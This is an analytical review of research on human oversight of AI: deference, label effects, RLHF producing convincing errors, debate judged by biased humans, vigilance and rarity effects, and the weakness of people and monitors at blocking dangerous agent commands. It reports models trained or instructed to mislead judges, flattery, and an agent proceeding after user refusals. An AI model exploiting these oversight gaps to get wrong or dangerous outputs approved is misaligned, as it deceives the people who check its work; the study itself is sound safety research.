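Giving a verdict before seeing the advice didn't improve accuracy. On the last ten recordings, participants who judged first were right 52% of the time, compared with 65% for those who saw the advice first. The change in accuracy across the four sets differed significantly between the groups, but the gap on the last ten was little more than one recording per person. With 24 people in each group, a gap that size could plausibly be due to chance. The experiment is much better evidence that judging first failed to help than that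 it does harm.

The clearest evidence of deference comes from the verdicts people recorded before seeing the advice. The accuracy of these initial verdicts didn't fall significantly over the experiment, even when the sound and display no longer matched, so mismatched or harder recordings don't explain the drop in final accuracy. After seeing the advice, people changed correct verdicts to wrong ones more often than the reverse. Their confidence in their initial verdicts also fell sooner than their trust in the system. Schlicker and colleagues tentatively suggest that the advertised 96% led participants to doubt themselves when they disagreed with the system.

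This also weakens the suggestion that the teachers in the EduPanel experiment were protected by scoring videos before they saw the AI's scores. The experiment had no comparison group that saw the AI's scores first. The teachers may have resisted the AI's bad scores because they were confident in their own opinion of a video, whereas participants in the heart-sound experiment rated their listening skills as only average.

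Writing down a verdict first could still be useful if someone other than the doctor looks at it. Suppose doctors working alone are right on 75% of recordings and their mistakes are unrelated to the software's. Their initial verdicts will disagree with the software on 30% of recordings when it is right 90% of the time, 50% when it is right half the time and 75% when it is always wrong. A hospital that tracked the rate of disagreement could spot the malfunction even if every doctor went on to accept the software's advice. Schlicker and colleagues similarly suggest that hospitals and developers may be better placed than busy doctors to detect malfunctions, because they can monitor results across many patients.

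A real malfunction would probably be subtler than one that makes the software wrong every time. Experienced doctors made up less than a quarter of the sample, though experience made no clear difference to the results. Participants had only a recording and a few details about each patient, but they worked in a quiet room with no other patients waiting, which should have made the errors easier to catch.

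### When people and AI together do worse than AI alone

Human reviewers can fail by rejecting correct advice as well as by deferring to wrong advice. On the first ten heart recordings, participants would have been right 90% of the time by following the advice, but they scored 81% because they too often overruled it when it was right. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes the same problem in diagnosis, where physicians frequently dismiss correct suggestions in favour of their own first impression.

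*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) is a meta-analysis of 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured how well people did alone, how well an AI did alone and how well the two did together. The meta-analysis reports differences as Hedges' $g$, roughly the gap between two averages divided by the standard deviation. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect and 0.5 a medium one.

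| Comparison | Hedges' $g$ |
|---|---|
| Together, compared with people alone | +0.64 |
| Together, compared with the better of the two alone | −0.23 |
| The same, for decisions between fixed options | −0.27 |
| The same, for creating content | +0.19 (not significantly different from zero) |
| The same, where people alone beat the AI | +0.46 |
| The same, where the AI alone beat people | −0.54 |

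People did much better with AI than without it, but on average the combination did worse than the person or the AI alone, whichever was stronger. Oversight usually means choosing between fixed options, such as accepting or rejecting an output, and this is the kind of task where the combination was less accurate than the stronger of the two.

Deference alone can't explain the −0.54. A person who always agreed with the AI would have matched its score, and $g$ would have been zero. People scored worse than the AI, so they must have overruled it when it was right more often than they corrected its mistakes. The people in these experiments were therefore poor at deciding *when* to defer. Some probably also deferred to wrong answers, but an overall score can't show how often.

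An experiment by Cabrera and colleagues, described in the meta-analysis, shows how much this depends on the person's own skill. The AI was 73% accurate on each of two tasks. People spotting fake hotel reviews were 55% accurate alone and 69% accurate with the AI, four points below the AI alone. People classifying birds were 81% accurate alone and 90% accurate with the AI. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at judging when to trust the AI.

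If that is right, the outlook for oversight has worsened since 2023, because AI now outperforms people on many more tasks. But the average result improved over the period, and Recchia and colleagues note that the experiments from 2022 and 2023 showed no overall effect. Neither explanations nor statements of the AI's confidence made a significant difference on average.

Most of these experiments gave people little chance to learn when the AI was wrong. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, reviewed the 74 papers behind the meta-analysis and found that only ten included a condition in which participants learned the correct answers as they worked. A typical participant did 30 trials in a single session, with no practice. The heart-sound procedure that Schlicker and colleagues describe doesn't include feedback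 either.

When people had both explanations and feedback, they tended to do better with the AI than either the human or the AI alone, whichever was stronger ($g$ = 0.30, though the uncertainty range includes zero). With explanations but no feedback, they clearly did worse than that baseline ($g$ = −0.31). This makes sense, because people who never find out which explanations led to wrong answers can't learn to recognize bad ones. Berger and colleagues point out that the evidence is correlational, since none of the experiments varied feedback alone.

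Overseers at work may find it hard to get such feedback. A doctor who wrongly overrules the software may find out when the patient comes back. If a programmer approves faulty code, the fault may surface months later in somebody else's project, or never. A company could supply this feedback by having specialists check a random sample of approved outputs and telling the original overseer what they found.

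### What an "AI" label does

Overseers usually know that they are judging a machine's work. Researchers can measure the effect of this knowledge by showing people identical work and changing only its stated source. *Why do experts miss AI's errors?* (Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos, 2026) used this method with 1,339 teachers in Greece. Each teacher saw a student's five answers to an exercise, a list stating which were correct, and a mark of 5 out of 10 attributed to either a colleague or an AI system. The teacher then gave their own mark.

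The mark of 5 was always wrong. For half of the teachers, the student had four correct answers and deserved an 8. For the other half, the student had one correct answer and deserved a 2. The table shows how far, on average, the teachers' own marks were from the mark the student deserved. A teacher who left the 5 unchanged would be 3 points away.

| Mark under review | Label says a colleague gave it | Label says an AI gave it |
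|---|---|---|
| Too harsh (5 instead of 8) | 1.38 | 1.58 |
| Too lenient (5 instead of 2) | 1.93 | 1.81 |

Teachers corrected the harsh mark less when they thought it came from an AI. The difference was 0.20 points before adjusting for differences between the teachers and 0.30 points (22%) after. The AI label made no significant difference to how much they corrected the lenient mark. That estimate is uncertain enough that the effect could be as large as it was for the harsh mark, but a combined analysis found that the label's effect depended on whether the mark was harsh or lenient.

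The label lowered the student's mark by only about a quarter of a point out of ten. A much bigger problem was that teachers stayed well short of the fair mark under either label, even though the list made it easy to work out. They seem to have given considerable weight to the existing mark simply because it was there. The survey took about seven minutes and no real student's grade depended on it, so teachers might correct more in practice.

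It's less clear why the harsh AI mark was more persuasive. Goulas and colleagues attribute most of the effect to teachers seeing the AI as more competent when it marked harshly. But they report that teachers rated the AI as less able than a human colleague in both scenarios, which is hard to reconcile with that explanation. Teachers gave these ratings after choosing a mark, so some may have been justifying that choice.

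Labelling a text as human-written can impair people's judgment of it more than labelling it as AI-written. In *Label Over Logic?*, Nahar, Tripto and colleagues (2026) asked 505 people in the US to rate the logic of 32 comments on news articles from 1 to 5. Half of the comments contained a fallacy, such as arguing that a practice must be right because it is traditional. People had written all of the comments with AI assistance, but participants saw one of four labels or none.

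| Label | Average rating of comments with a fallacy |
|---|---|
| Written by a human | 3.35 |
| Written by a human with AI assistance | 3.37 |
| Written by AI with human assistance | 2.59 |
| Written by AI | 2.53 |
| No label | 2.40 |

Comments without a fallacy averaged 3.84 and got similar ratings under every label. The human labels therefore made people worse at telling sound arguments from bad ones, rather than more generous overall. People who saw those labels also finished about three minutes sooner, which suggests that they read less carefully, but they were no less confident in their ratings.

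Telling participants that a person had written a fallacious comment raised its rating by almost a full point, which is surprising because most readers would already assume that a person had written an ordinary comment on a news site. The participants were members of the public judging short comments, not specialists approving work, so the result needs repeating with professional overseers before anyone relies on it.

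Labels seem to cause over-acceptance when they suggest that the source is good at the task. The label "human" did this in the comment experiment, and "AI" can do it for advice on a decision, especially when the system seems capable. *Beyond the Steeper Curve* (2026) describes an experiment by Klingbeil, Gruetzner and Schreck in which just knowing that advice came from an AI could lead people to over-rely on it in risky decisions, even when it conflicted with other information or their own interests. The teachers' deference to harsh marks fits this pattern, since strictness may look like a sign of competence.

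The opposite reaction is more common when people judge writing. Nahar and colleagues cite experiments on news, creative content and writing tasks in which people marked work down because they thought an AI had been involved. An overseer with this attitude might reject good outputs or change what was already right. There is much less evidence that an AI label makes specialists do this when they check facts or reasoning. The study of teachers couldn't have shown it, because every mark they reviewed was wrong. The comment experiment could have, but people rated sound comments just as highly when they were labelled as AI-written.

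## Outputs that persuade without being correct

An overseer can approve a wrong output because its content or style is convincing. Persuasion is independent of correctness when these features make people more likely to accept an output without making it more likely to be right. This differs from deference, which depends on the source of the output. For example, a manager might approve a report because it contains a precise figure that an AI system made up. The figure might have been just as convincing in a colleague's report.

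Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, ran an experiment that roughly separates the effect of what an AI writes from the effect of knowing that an answer came from an AI. They had 420 students answer 30 questions on subjects such as physics and probability, then picked the question each student had answered correctly with the most confidence. Some students saw a single line in which an AI assistant gave the wrong answer. Others discussed the question with GPT-4.5, which was told to argue for the wrong answer and allowed to lie. After seeing the line, 17% of students changed their minds, compared with 42% after the conversation. The line gave students no reason to believe it except its source, so most of the difference probably came from what the model wrote.

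Feedback made students harder to mislead. After four conversations in which the model was wrong every time, it persuaded 48% of the students who hadn't learned the correct answers and 21% of those who had.

### How training can reward convincing errors

GPT-4.5 had instructions to mislead the students, and overseers rarely review systems with such instructions. But training on human approval can produce convincing errors even if neither the developer nor the model intends to deceive anyone, because it makes the model produce more of whatever people approve.

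Suppose a model answers 50 of 100 questions correctly. Raters approve 80% of its right answers and 20% of its wrong ones, which are clumsy enough to spot easily, so it gets 40 + 10 = 50 approvals. If the model then learns to write polished wrong answers and raters approve 70% of them, it gets 40 + 35 = 75 approvals. The false acceptance rate has risen from 20% to 70%, and a developer who looked only at approvals would conclude that the model had improved by half, even though it still answers only 50 questions correctly.

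If the model could learn to answer the other 50 questions correctly, it would get 80 approvals, so training would favour correct answers. The danger is therefore greatest when a model can't learn the right answer, or when raters approve convincing errors as often as correct answers.

### Wen and colleagues' experiment

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) was the first systematic test of this idea with human judges. In the reading task, 35 people, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, had three minutes to decide which of two answers to a question about a long passage was right. They could see the passage, the model's choice and its argument. In the programming task, ten students had ten minutes to decide whether a program was correct, and could run it on their own test cases. Judges assessed outputs from before and after RLHF without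 knowing which were which.

The researchers trained the reading model in two ways. One used a reward model built from people's verdicts on similar arguments, and the other used general preferences between chatbot answers. They rewarded the programming model for passing the two simplest tests for each problem, because people in a pilot study had mostly relied on a few simple tests.

| Task and reward | Rise in approval | Judges' error rate | False acceptance rate |
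|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, verdicts on similar arguments | 6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading, general preferences | 9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming | 14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Training hardly changed how often the outputs were correct, but false acceptance rose by 24.1 points on reading questions with the first reward and by 18.3 points on programming. These rates cover only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, so a change in which questions it got wrong can't explain the rise.

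In the first row, the judges ended up doing slightly worse than a coin toss. Roughly half the answers were wrong, so accepting 65% of the wrong ones would by itself produce an error rate of only about 33%. The judges must also have rejected about half of the correct answers.

After training, the reading model was better at inventing evidence, quoting selectively and keeping its arguments consistent. The programming model wrote code that was harder to follow but passed the simple tests judges tended to try. One judge declared a program certainly correct after it passed all four tests they ran, although it passed only 26.8% of the benchmark's tests. Lack of effort doesn't explain the judges' errors. They used the full three minutes on reading questions both before and after the model was trained, and spent slightly longer on the programs written after training (558 seconds compared with 540).

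When Wen and colleagues rewarded only correct outputs, accuracy improved and false acceptance rose much less. They also tested a method for detecting deception from a model's internal activity. It had worked almost perfectly on a model deliberately trained to write flawed code, but did little better than chance on their own model. A detector built to recognise deliberate deception may therefore miss errors that became convincing through ordinary training.

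### A failed replication

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, found serious flaws in the original study's training. The code cut the stories so short that about 86% to 88% of the reading questions could not be answered from what remained. The reward model wasn't given the story, so it could only reward arguments for sounding plausible. When they reran the original code, the trained model chose the same option, either A or B, about 98% of the time.

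They then repeated the general-preference version with the full stories, a newer model (Llama 3.1) and instructions to reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%. When they shortened the stories again and changed nothing else, the model did little better than guessing, so access to the full story mattered a lot. They didn't rerun the programming experiment, but found that its code had also cut off about a third of the problems. A tight limit on program length may have encouraged dense programs that were hard to read.

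Wen and colleagues replied to the critique in another version of it, *Do Language Models Really Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. They argued that cutting long texts is common outside the largest AI companies, and that withholding the story from the reward model imitated people who have no time to check a long article. The point about busy people is reasonable, but it doesn't justify hiding most of the story from the model that had to answer, since a developer would try hard to avoid training a model on questions it can't answer.

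The original experiment is therefore good evidence that people accept more errors when a model can learn to sound right but not to be right, but weak evidence that ordinary RLHF has this effect. A similar situation could still arise without a bug, for example if developers train a model on research questions beyond its ability.

The replication didn't include human judges, so it didn't test whether the improved model's errors had become more convincing. The model was still wrong 28% of the time, and those errors may have been harder to spot than before. Suppose people's false acceptance rate had risen from 46.7% to 70.2%, as it did in the original study. The share of all answers that were both wrong and accepted would still have fallen, from about 24% to 20%, but reviewers would have been much worse at catching the errors that remained.

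Replications of the part with human judges using current models are hard to find. *Machine Bullshit* (2025) reports that RLHF raised the share of replies with a perfect satisfaction rating to more than 80%. In one of its tests, empty rhetoric, vague wording, unsupported claims and literally true but misleading statements also became more common. These results fit the feedback loop, but a misleading reply doesn't always lead a judge to the wrong verdict. The study by Zhu and colleagues described earlier found that preference training could make errors harder to catch, but it mostly used language models as raters.

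### Explanations that help when they are right

Even without a training loop, an explanation can do harm if it makes right and wrong answers equally convincing. In *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness*, Si, Goyal and colleagues (2023) had 80 people judge whether claims were true. Other people had written the claims to be deceptive, and half were true. One group had no help, one read passages from Wikipedia, and one read explanations by GPT-3.5, an early ChatGPT model, which reached the right conclusion 78% of the time.

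| Help | Accuracy overall | Accuracy where GPT-3.5 was right | Accuracy where GPT-3.5 was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 59% | 61% | 49% |
| Wikipedia passages | 73% | 79% | 54% |
| GPT-3.5's explanation | 74% | 87% | 35% |

People were almost equally accurate overall with GPT-3.5's explanations and with passages, but they took about one minute per claim with explanations and two and a half with passages. When the explanation was wrong, people did much worse than those with no help. Someone who agreed with GPT-3.5 every time would have scored about 78%, slightly higher than the people who read its explanations.

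Participants' comments suggest that some found the explanations convincing, especially when they contained quotations, even if the quotations or the reasoning were wrong. Others knew nothing about the topic and just trusted ChatGPT. One further group saw arguments for both sides, and another saw an explanation together with the passages. Both were less likely to follow GPT-3.5 when it was wrong, but neither was more accurate overall than the people who had only the passages. Each group had only 16 people, so small differences don't mean much.

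The results are less clear with a newer model. In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) showed high-school graduates DeepSeek-R1's answers to difficult maths, physics and chemistry problems. Each person saw four right answers and four wrong ones. The last column is calculated from the other two.

| What people saw with the answer | Wrong answers accepted | Right answers accepted | Sensitivity ($d'$) |
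|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 54.2% | 60.4% | 0.2 |
| An argument that the answer was right | 58.0% | 74.0% | 0.4 |
| Arguments for and against the answer | 46.9% | 67.7% | 0.5 |
| The model's full reasoning | 54.0% | 75.0% | 0.6 |

Palod and colleagues' data give little support to their conclusion that one-sided explanations and reasoning traces are "persuasive but not informative". One-sided explanations raised acceptance of right answers by about 14 points and of wrong answers by only four, and people who saw the model's reasoning accepted no more wrong answers than those who saw no explanation. Only showing both sides noticeably lowered acceptance of wrong answers, and that difference could be due to chance because each group judged only about 100 wrong answers.

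More worryingly, no group judged more than 60.4% of the answers correctly, when guessing would get 50%. When people said a reasoning trace had helped them understand the answer, they accepted the answer 87% of the time but judged it correctly only 56% of the time. Asking reviewers whether an explanation was helpful is therefore a bad way to find out whether it helped them judge.

### Flattery, length and a withdrawn model

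Some features persuade people without adding argument. *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this* (2026) summarises earlier research in which raters and reward models favoured longer replies, lists, bold text, links, emojis and agreement with the user's views. Much of the measured gain from preference training came from length. If raters pick the longer of two equally accurate replies 60% of the time, a model that has learned only to write more will win 60% of comparisons with its predecessor. In an experiment by Steyvers and colleagues, longer explanations also made people more confident without making them better at spotting errors.

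In their four experiments, Jones and colleagues found that when an AI's opening message contained flattery, the odds that it would change the person's mind were about 2.5 times as high. This analysis adjusted for whether the person had begun by disagreeing or asking probing questions, but the researchers didn't assign flattery at random, so it may not be the cause. Flattery also isn't necessary for persuasion. GPT-5 used it in only 8% of conversations, compared with 40% for GPT-4.5 on the same questions, and was still more persuasive than human advisers.

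The clearest real-world case is an update to GPT-4o that OpenAI released in April 2025 and began withdrawing within days. The updated model flattered ChatGPT users and endorsed their doubts, anger and impulsive plans. OpenAI later said it had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which had probably weakened the main reward that had limited flattery. Users in small trials had seemed to like the update. Some expert testers had found the model's behaviour slightly off, but OpenAI gave more weight to the positive results and released it.

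This case shows that approval can mislead an experienced developer, but users' ratings differ from paid annotators' verdicts. Chandna and colleagues accept that training on user feedback has led released systems to mislead people, but they doubt that Wen and colleagues' experiment shows how often training on annotators' feedback has the same effect. Annotators usually have instructions to check for accuracy, and flattery aimed at somebody else may sway them less.

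### Style in debates about detective stories

*AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues, 2026) tested whether style can influence the judge even in a debate. In 68 AI-written debates about four detective stories, one side accused the real culprit and the other accused an innocent suspect. Each of 369 participants read one debate and chose a suspect, with a small bonus for choosing correctly.

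In 64 of the debates, one side tried to exploit a bias in human judgement by using anchoring, logical fallacies, jargon or verbosity. This was sometimes the side accusing the culprit and sometimes the other side, so the researchers could separate the effect of style from the effect of being right. Overall, these styles shifted verdicts by 8.6 percentage points towards the side that used them (95% confidence interval 2.9 to 14.2). If judges would otherwise have split evenly, that side would win about 59% of the time.

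The estimates for the individual styles ranged from 7.1 points for fallacies to 11.1 for verbosity, but none was statistically significant, so the experiment doesn't show which of the four styles works. The overall figure probably also overstates the effect of a typical attempt, because the researchers kept an altered debate only if it moved at least one of six AI judges towards the altered side and none away from it. This screening is somewhat realistic, though, since a developer training debaters to win would also select for successful arguments.

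Participants who correctly identified the altered side chose it 48% of the time, compared with 63% for the others. Noticing a manipulative style may protect people, but the researchers asked about bias only after the verdict, so some participants may have called a side biased because they had already rejected it.

Judges were right 63% of the time when the side accusing the culprit spoke first and 41% when it spoke second. Liu and colleagues interpret this as an effect of speaking order. However, every debate about a given story used the same order, so the comparison is between two different pairs of stories, and the pair with the lower accuracy may have been harder. The 8.6-point result doesn't have this problem, because the altered style appeared on both sides of every story.

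### Whether truth has an advantage in argument

For debate to improve human verdicts by making lies harder to sustain, false answers must contain flaws that an opponent can find and explain. Judges must give those flaws more weight than they give to style, and training must lead debaters to rely on honest arguments.

#### Whether lies are harder to sustain

Some false claims are hard to defend under questioning. In experiments by Jones and colleagues, AI advisers gave up in 8% of the conversations in which they had to defend a wrong answer, but in only one of the 1,467 in which they defended the right one. Almost half of the cases in which they gave up on a wrong answer involved a single puzzle about a sourdough starter that doubles in size every day. The wrong answer to that puzzle is easy to refute with arithmetic. On 11 of the 30 questions, no adviser gave up. GPT-5 didn't give up in any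 of its 702 conversations, but the researchers had by then removed the two questions on which advisers gave up most often.

Human advisers changed the other person's mind 65% of the time when they argued for the truth and 33% when they argued for a falsehood. For GPT-5, the figures were 78% and 63%, a difference that could be due to chance. The experiment was too small to establish that arguing for the truth helps human advisers more than AI ones, but it gives little reason to assume that a lie a person would struggle to defend will also be hard for a model to defend.

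#### Whether judges can recognise the truth

True arguments seem to persuade better than false ones mainly when the judge already knows something. Jones and colleagues combined 677 conversations in which the AI disagreed with the person and its track record couldn't affect the comparison. The AI succeeded 81% of the time when it argued for the truth and 71% when it argued for a falsehood. The estimated advantage for the truth was only about one percentage point among people who had been 50% confident in their answer, but about 17 points among those who had been 90% confident. Nearly all of this advantage came from confident people who were right and resisted a false argument. The truth had almost no advantage when people were unsure, which is when overseers are most likely to need help.

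*Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies* (2026) found that models were, on average, about as good at increasing belief in conspiracy theories as at reducing it. But very large changes in belief were more common when the model argued against the conspiracy, so the truth may have an advantage in persuading people to abandon a belief completely.

Even when an opponent finds a flaw, the judge may not be able to follow the explanation. A dishonest debater might make an argument so complicated that nobody can identify the faulty step in the time available. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026) notes that an existing set of debate rules avoids this problem, but only for questions that split into sufficiently stable smaller ones. The detective stories don't obviously split this way, since the same clue can often support either suspect.

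Aside from any role in exposing lies, debate may help judges by giving them evidence they lack. In the reading experiments described earlier, debaters could quote from a story that the judge couldn't see. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) points out that debate's advantage shrinks when the judge can read the passage. Some of the benefit therefore probably came from access to evidence, which wouldn't help a judge who has all the evidence but can't understand it.

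#### What defenders of debate can reply

Most of the evidence against a truth advantage comes from conversations with a single adviser (consultancy), so it can't show that debate fails. Rahman and colleagues and Carro and colleagues both found that accuracy improved after debate but not after consultancy. Carro and colleagues also found that less confident judges benefited more from debate, which is encouraging because truth had almost no advantage for them with a single adviser. They report that the improvement carried over to related subtopics, but that rise, from 50.6% to 58.4%, had a p-value of 1.0, so it isn't evidence of an effect.

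Liu and colleagues studied debate, but when they changed one side's style, they left the other side's speeches unchanged. The opponent therefore could not point out a fallacy or translate the jargon, which a trained debater should do. The experiment also had no condition in which a single adviser used the same styles. An 8.6-point shift in debate could still be an improvement if those styles would have shifted verdicts by 20 points without an opponent.

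Designers of debates can also limit what debaters may say and tell judges how to assess it. Liu and colleagues suggest asking judges to consider the evidence, the logic and the replies separately before they decide. Participants who mentioned physical evidence when explaining their verdict were right 77% of the time, compared with 46% for the others. Those who mentioned it may simply have been better detectives, though, so someone would have to test whether directing other judges to the physical evidence helps.

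These replies justify more work on debate, but they don't establish that honest arguments will win once developers train models on the verdicts. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* acknowledges that this also depends on whether training explores enough to find honest strategies and settles on them. Liu and colleagues told their models which styles to use, so their experiment can't show whether training would produce those styles. A more direct test would train two debaters to win human verdicts and measure whether judges' catch rate rises or falls as the debaters improve.

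## Fatigue, habit and rare errors

A judge who isn't deferring to the system or falling for a persuasive argument may still miss an error at the end of a long shift or after approving a hundred harmless requests in a row. People tend to use "fatigue" for four different problems that have different remedies.

| Problem | What makes it worse | How to test for it |
|---|---|---|
| Tiredness over time | Working for longer without rest | Plant similar errors early and late in a session |
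| Habituation | Seeing the same kind of prompt again and again | Change how the prompt looks and see if people read it |
| Rarity | A low base rate of error | Show the same errors among more or fewer correct outputs |
| Overload | More material than the reviewer has time to read | Cut the volume or allow more time |

Someone approving a coding agent's commands may have all four problems at once. A break would help a tired reviewer, but dangerous commands would still be rare.

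### Watching for a signal

During the Second World War, British airborne radar operators missed more German submarines the longer they were on watch. The psychologist Norman Mackworth reproduced the problem in the laboratory by having people watch a clock hand for two hours and report when it made a double jump. Accuracy fell by about 10% in the first half hour and more slowly after that, according to *Vigilance and Target Detection*. Psychologists call this decline the vigilance decrement. In many later experiments, it was complete within 20 to 35 minutes, and at least half of it came in the first 15.

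*The vigilance decrement* (Klein and Feltmate, 2025) reports that a half-hour break, a telephone call or feedback on performance could reduce or remove the decline, but urging people to pay attention had no effect. The review also covers a long dispute over what gets worse. People might become less able to tell signals from background (lower sensitivity), become more reluctant to report a signal (a higher criterion), or stop looking for a while. In many experiments, false alarms fell along with detections and sensitivity didn't change, which suggests reluctance. *Understanding vigilance and its decrement* (Hemmerich, Luna and colleagues, 2025) cites recent experiments in which reluctance and lapses of attention robustly predicted the decline but loss of sensitivity didn't.

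Telling reviewers to object more readily could help if they have become reluctant to object, but not if they have stopped looking for errors.

### Missing errors because they are rare

Rarity makes people more likely to miss things, even when they are fresh and can take as long as they like. *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers* describes an experiment by Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues in which people searched displays for a target. They missed 7% of targets when half of the displays contained one, 16% when a tenth did and 30% when one in a hundred did. Other researchers have replicated this many times.

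The effect also seems to occur among specialists at work. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, slipped 50 mammograms showing cancer and 50 normal ones into a hospital's screening queue over nine months. This raised the share of cases with cancer from about 0.3% to only about 1%. Later, six of the hospital's 14 radiologists read all 100 in one laboratory session, where half the cases had cancer.

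| Setting | Cancers missed | False alarms | Sensitivity ($d'$) | Criterion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clinic, about 1% with cancer | 30% | 20% | 1.4 | 0.2 |
| Laboratory, 50% with cancer | 12% | 27% | 1.8 | −0.3 |

The last two columns come from the formulas given earlier. The radiologists were more reluctant to report cancer in the clinic than in the laboratory, as the laboratory research would predict. Their sensitivity also looks lower in the clinic, but with only 50 cancers the difference could be due to chance. All six laboratory readers found seven of the 15 cancers that the clinic missed, so those seven can't have been too faint to see.

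The two settings differed in more than the share of cancers. Radiologists in the laboratory knew they were in an experiment and that no patient depended on them. Evans and colleagues argue that this should have made them less motivated and so more likely to miss cancers. But working radiologists also have interruptions and a queue of cases, so the rarity of cancers may not explain the whole gap.

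Miss rates can rise much further when targets are even rarer. *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*, from the Association for Psychological Science, describes a baggage-screening game in which players spotted 92% of the illegal items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. Players had less practice at recognising the rarest items, which probably explains some of the difference.

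These results qualify the earlier calculations, which assumed that a judge catches the same share of errors however rare they are. If Wolfe's miss rates applied to AI outputs, reviewers checking 1,000 outputs would miss 35 errors if 500 outputs were wrong and three if ten were wrong, so a better system would still leave fewer errors overall. But a company that had measured a 93% catch rate on a test set where half the outputs were wrong would expect 0.7 of the ten errors to get through, less than a quarter of the three that would.

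The low-prevalence effect is hard to remove. Wolfe and colleagues tried seven remedies, including slower responses and searching in pairs, according to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*. The only one that worked was inserting short bursts of trials with frequent targets and telling people how they had done, but it also produced more false alarms. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, published in 2026, still describes the effect as particularly stubborn.

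### One dangerous command and 1,053 testers

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports the largest test of people approving an AI agent's actions. Claude Code, the company's coding agent, traditionally asked permission before running commands. A research vendor recruited 1,053 paid professional testers, who knew they were in a coding study but not which behaviour it would measure. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Nothing dangerous ran even if the tester approved it.

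Only 143 testers (13.6%) blocked the command. Anthropic also ran the commands through auto mode, in which a second AI program checks each action and blocks those that look destructive, irreversible or aimed outside the user's environment. Auto mode blocked 937 (89%). The table shows how the verdicts overlapped.

| | Auto mode blocked | Auto mode allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester blocked | 137 | 6 | 143 |
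| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

The testers caught 5% of the commands that auto mode missed (6 of 116). Requiring approval from both auto mode and a tester would have raised the share blocked from 89.0% to 89.6%, so on this evidence a typical tester adds almost nothing as a second check.

Testers blocked about 17% of the dangerous commands that appeared early in a session and about 5% of those that appeared after 50 or more prompts. The decline is steep, but testers approved most of the dangerous commands even early on. If they had kept blocking 17% throughout, they would have stopped about 179 commands instead of 143, so the decline accounts for about 36 of the 910 wrong approvals, or 4%.

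Tiredness from the session can't explain why 83% of testers approved a dangerous command early on. Habit could explain some of the approvals, because professional testers may have clicked through similar prompts for months before the study. Other testers may not have understood the command, or may have seen no reason to protect a test environment that held none of their own work. A programmer whose own files were at risk might be much more careful.

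The fall from 17% to 5% may not be due to fatigue either. Anthropic doesn't say that it randomised how many prompts each tester saw before the dangerous one. Suppose half the testers are careful and block 29% of dangerous commands, while the other half are hasty and block 5%. Early in the session the average is 17%. If only the hasty testers get through 50 prompts, the rate after that is 5%, even though nobody has become less careful.

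The comparison with auto mode is also incomplete because Anthropic reports no false rejection rate for either the testers or the program. A program that blocked everything would have scored 100%. Auto mode doesn't block everything. About 10% of sessions at Gusto, one of the companies using it, included a block, but this figure doesn't show how many of those blocks were mistakes.

Anthropic also had a commercial interest in the result, because it published the study while announcing that auto mode would become the default for most individual and team subscribers. In *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, the software developer Willison (2026) agrees that constant approval requests don't produce safe behaviour. But he points out that auto mode still let through 11% of the commands, and he wants more independent confirmation of the company's claims about resisting malicious instructions.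 Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

These limits make 13.6% a poor estimate of what programmers would catch in their own projects, but even allowing for them, it doesn't look like adequate oversight.

### What a 97% approval rate shows

In ordinary use, people approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts. Anthropic takes this as a sign that many users approve by reflex. But if no more than 3% of requests deserve refusal, a perfect reviewer would also approve at least 97% of them. To work out what share of harmful requests people catch, one would need to know how many requests were harmful, as well as the approval rate.

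Anthropic contrasts the 97% with the plans Claude presents, which users reject 39% of the time. This shows that users are willing to push back. However, people often reject a plan because they would prefer a different design, and a routine command to list files gives them much less to disagree with. The comparison therefore doesn't show how many more commands they would refuse if they read every one.

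Users' settings are better evidence that people tire of the permission prompts. By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written a rule letting some shell commands run without a prompt, and many of these rules were broad enough to allow almost any command. A quarter of interactive sessions began with permission checks switched off.

Avoiding the prompts can cause problems. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 user reports of problems with agents and files, and found that weaknesses in user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, the user had allowed actions to go ahead automatically, in some cases to avoid answering hundreds of prompts per session. In 31, including some of those 80, the prompt was uninformative. For example, a request to run "python3 setup.py" looks routine, but the script could contain anything. A break or a shorter queue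 would not solve this problem, because a well-rested person reading the request for the first time could not judge it any better.

These reports can't give a failure rate, because people seldom report the sessions in which nothing went wrong. But they show why developers should be careful about learning from approvals. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of how software practitioners make these decisions, argues that repeated approval may reflect habit, fatigue or a need to keep moving rather than growing trust. One interviewee had refused several requests, but the agent continued another way.

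### Habituation in code review

If reviewers become habituated, they should approve more and check less over time. Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *Habituation at the Gate*, looked for this pattern in 11,429 reviews of code that AI agents had submitted to public software projects. Each of the 400 reviewers had assessed at least ten submissions, over up to seven months in 2025.

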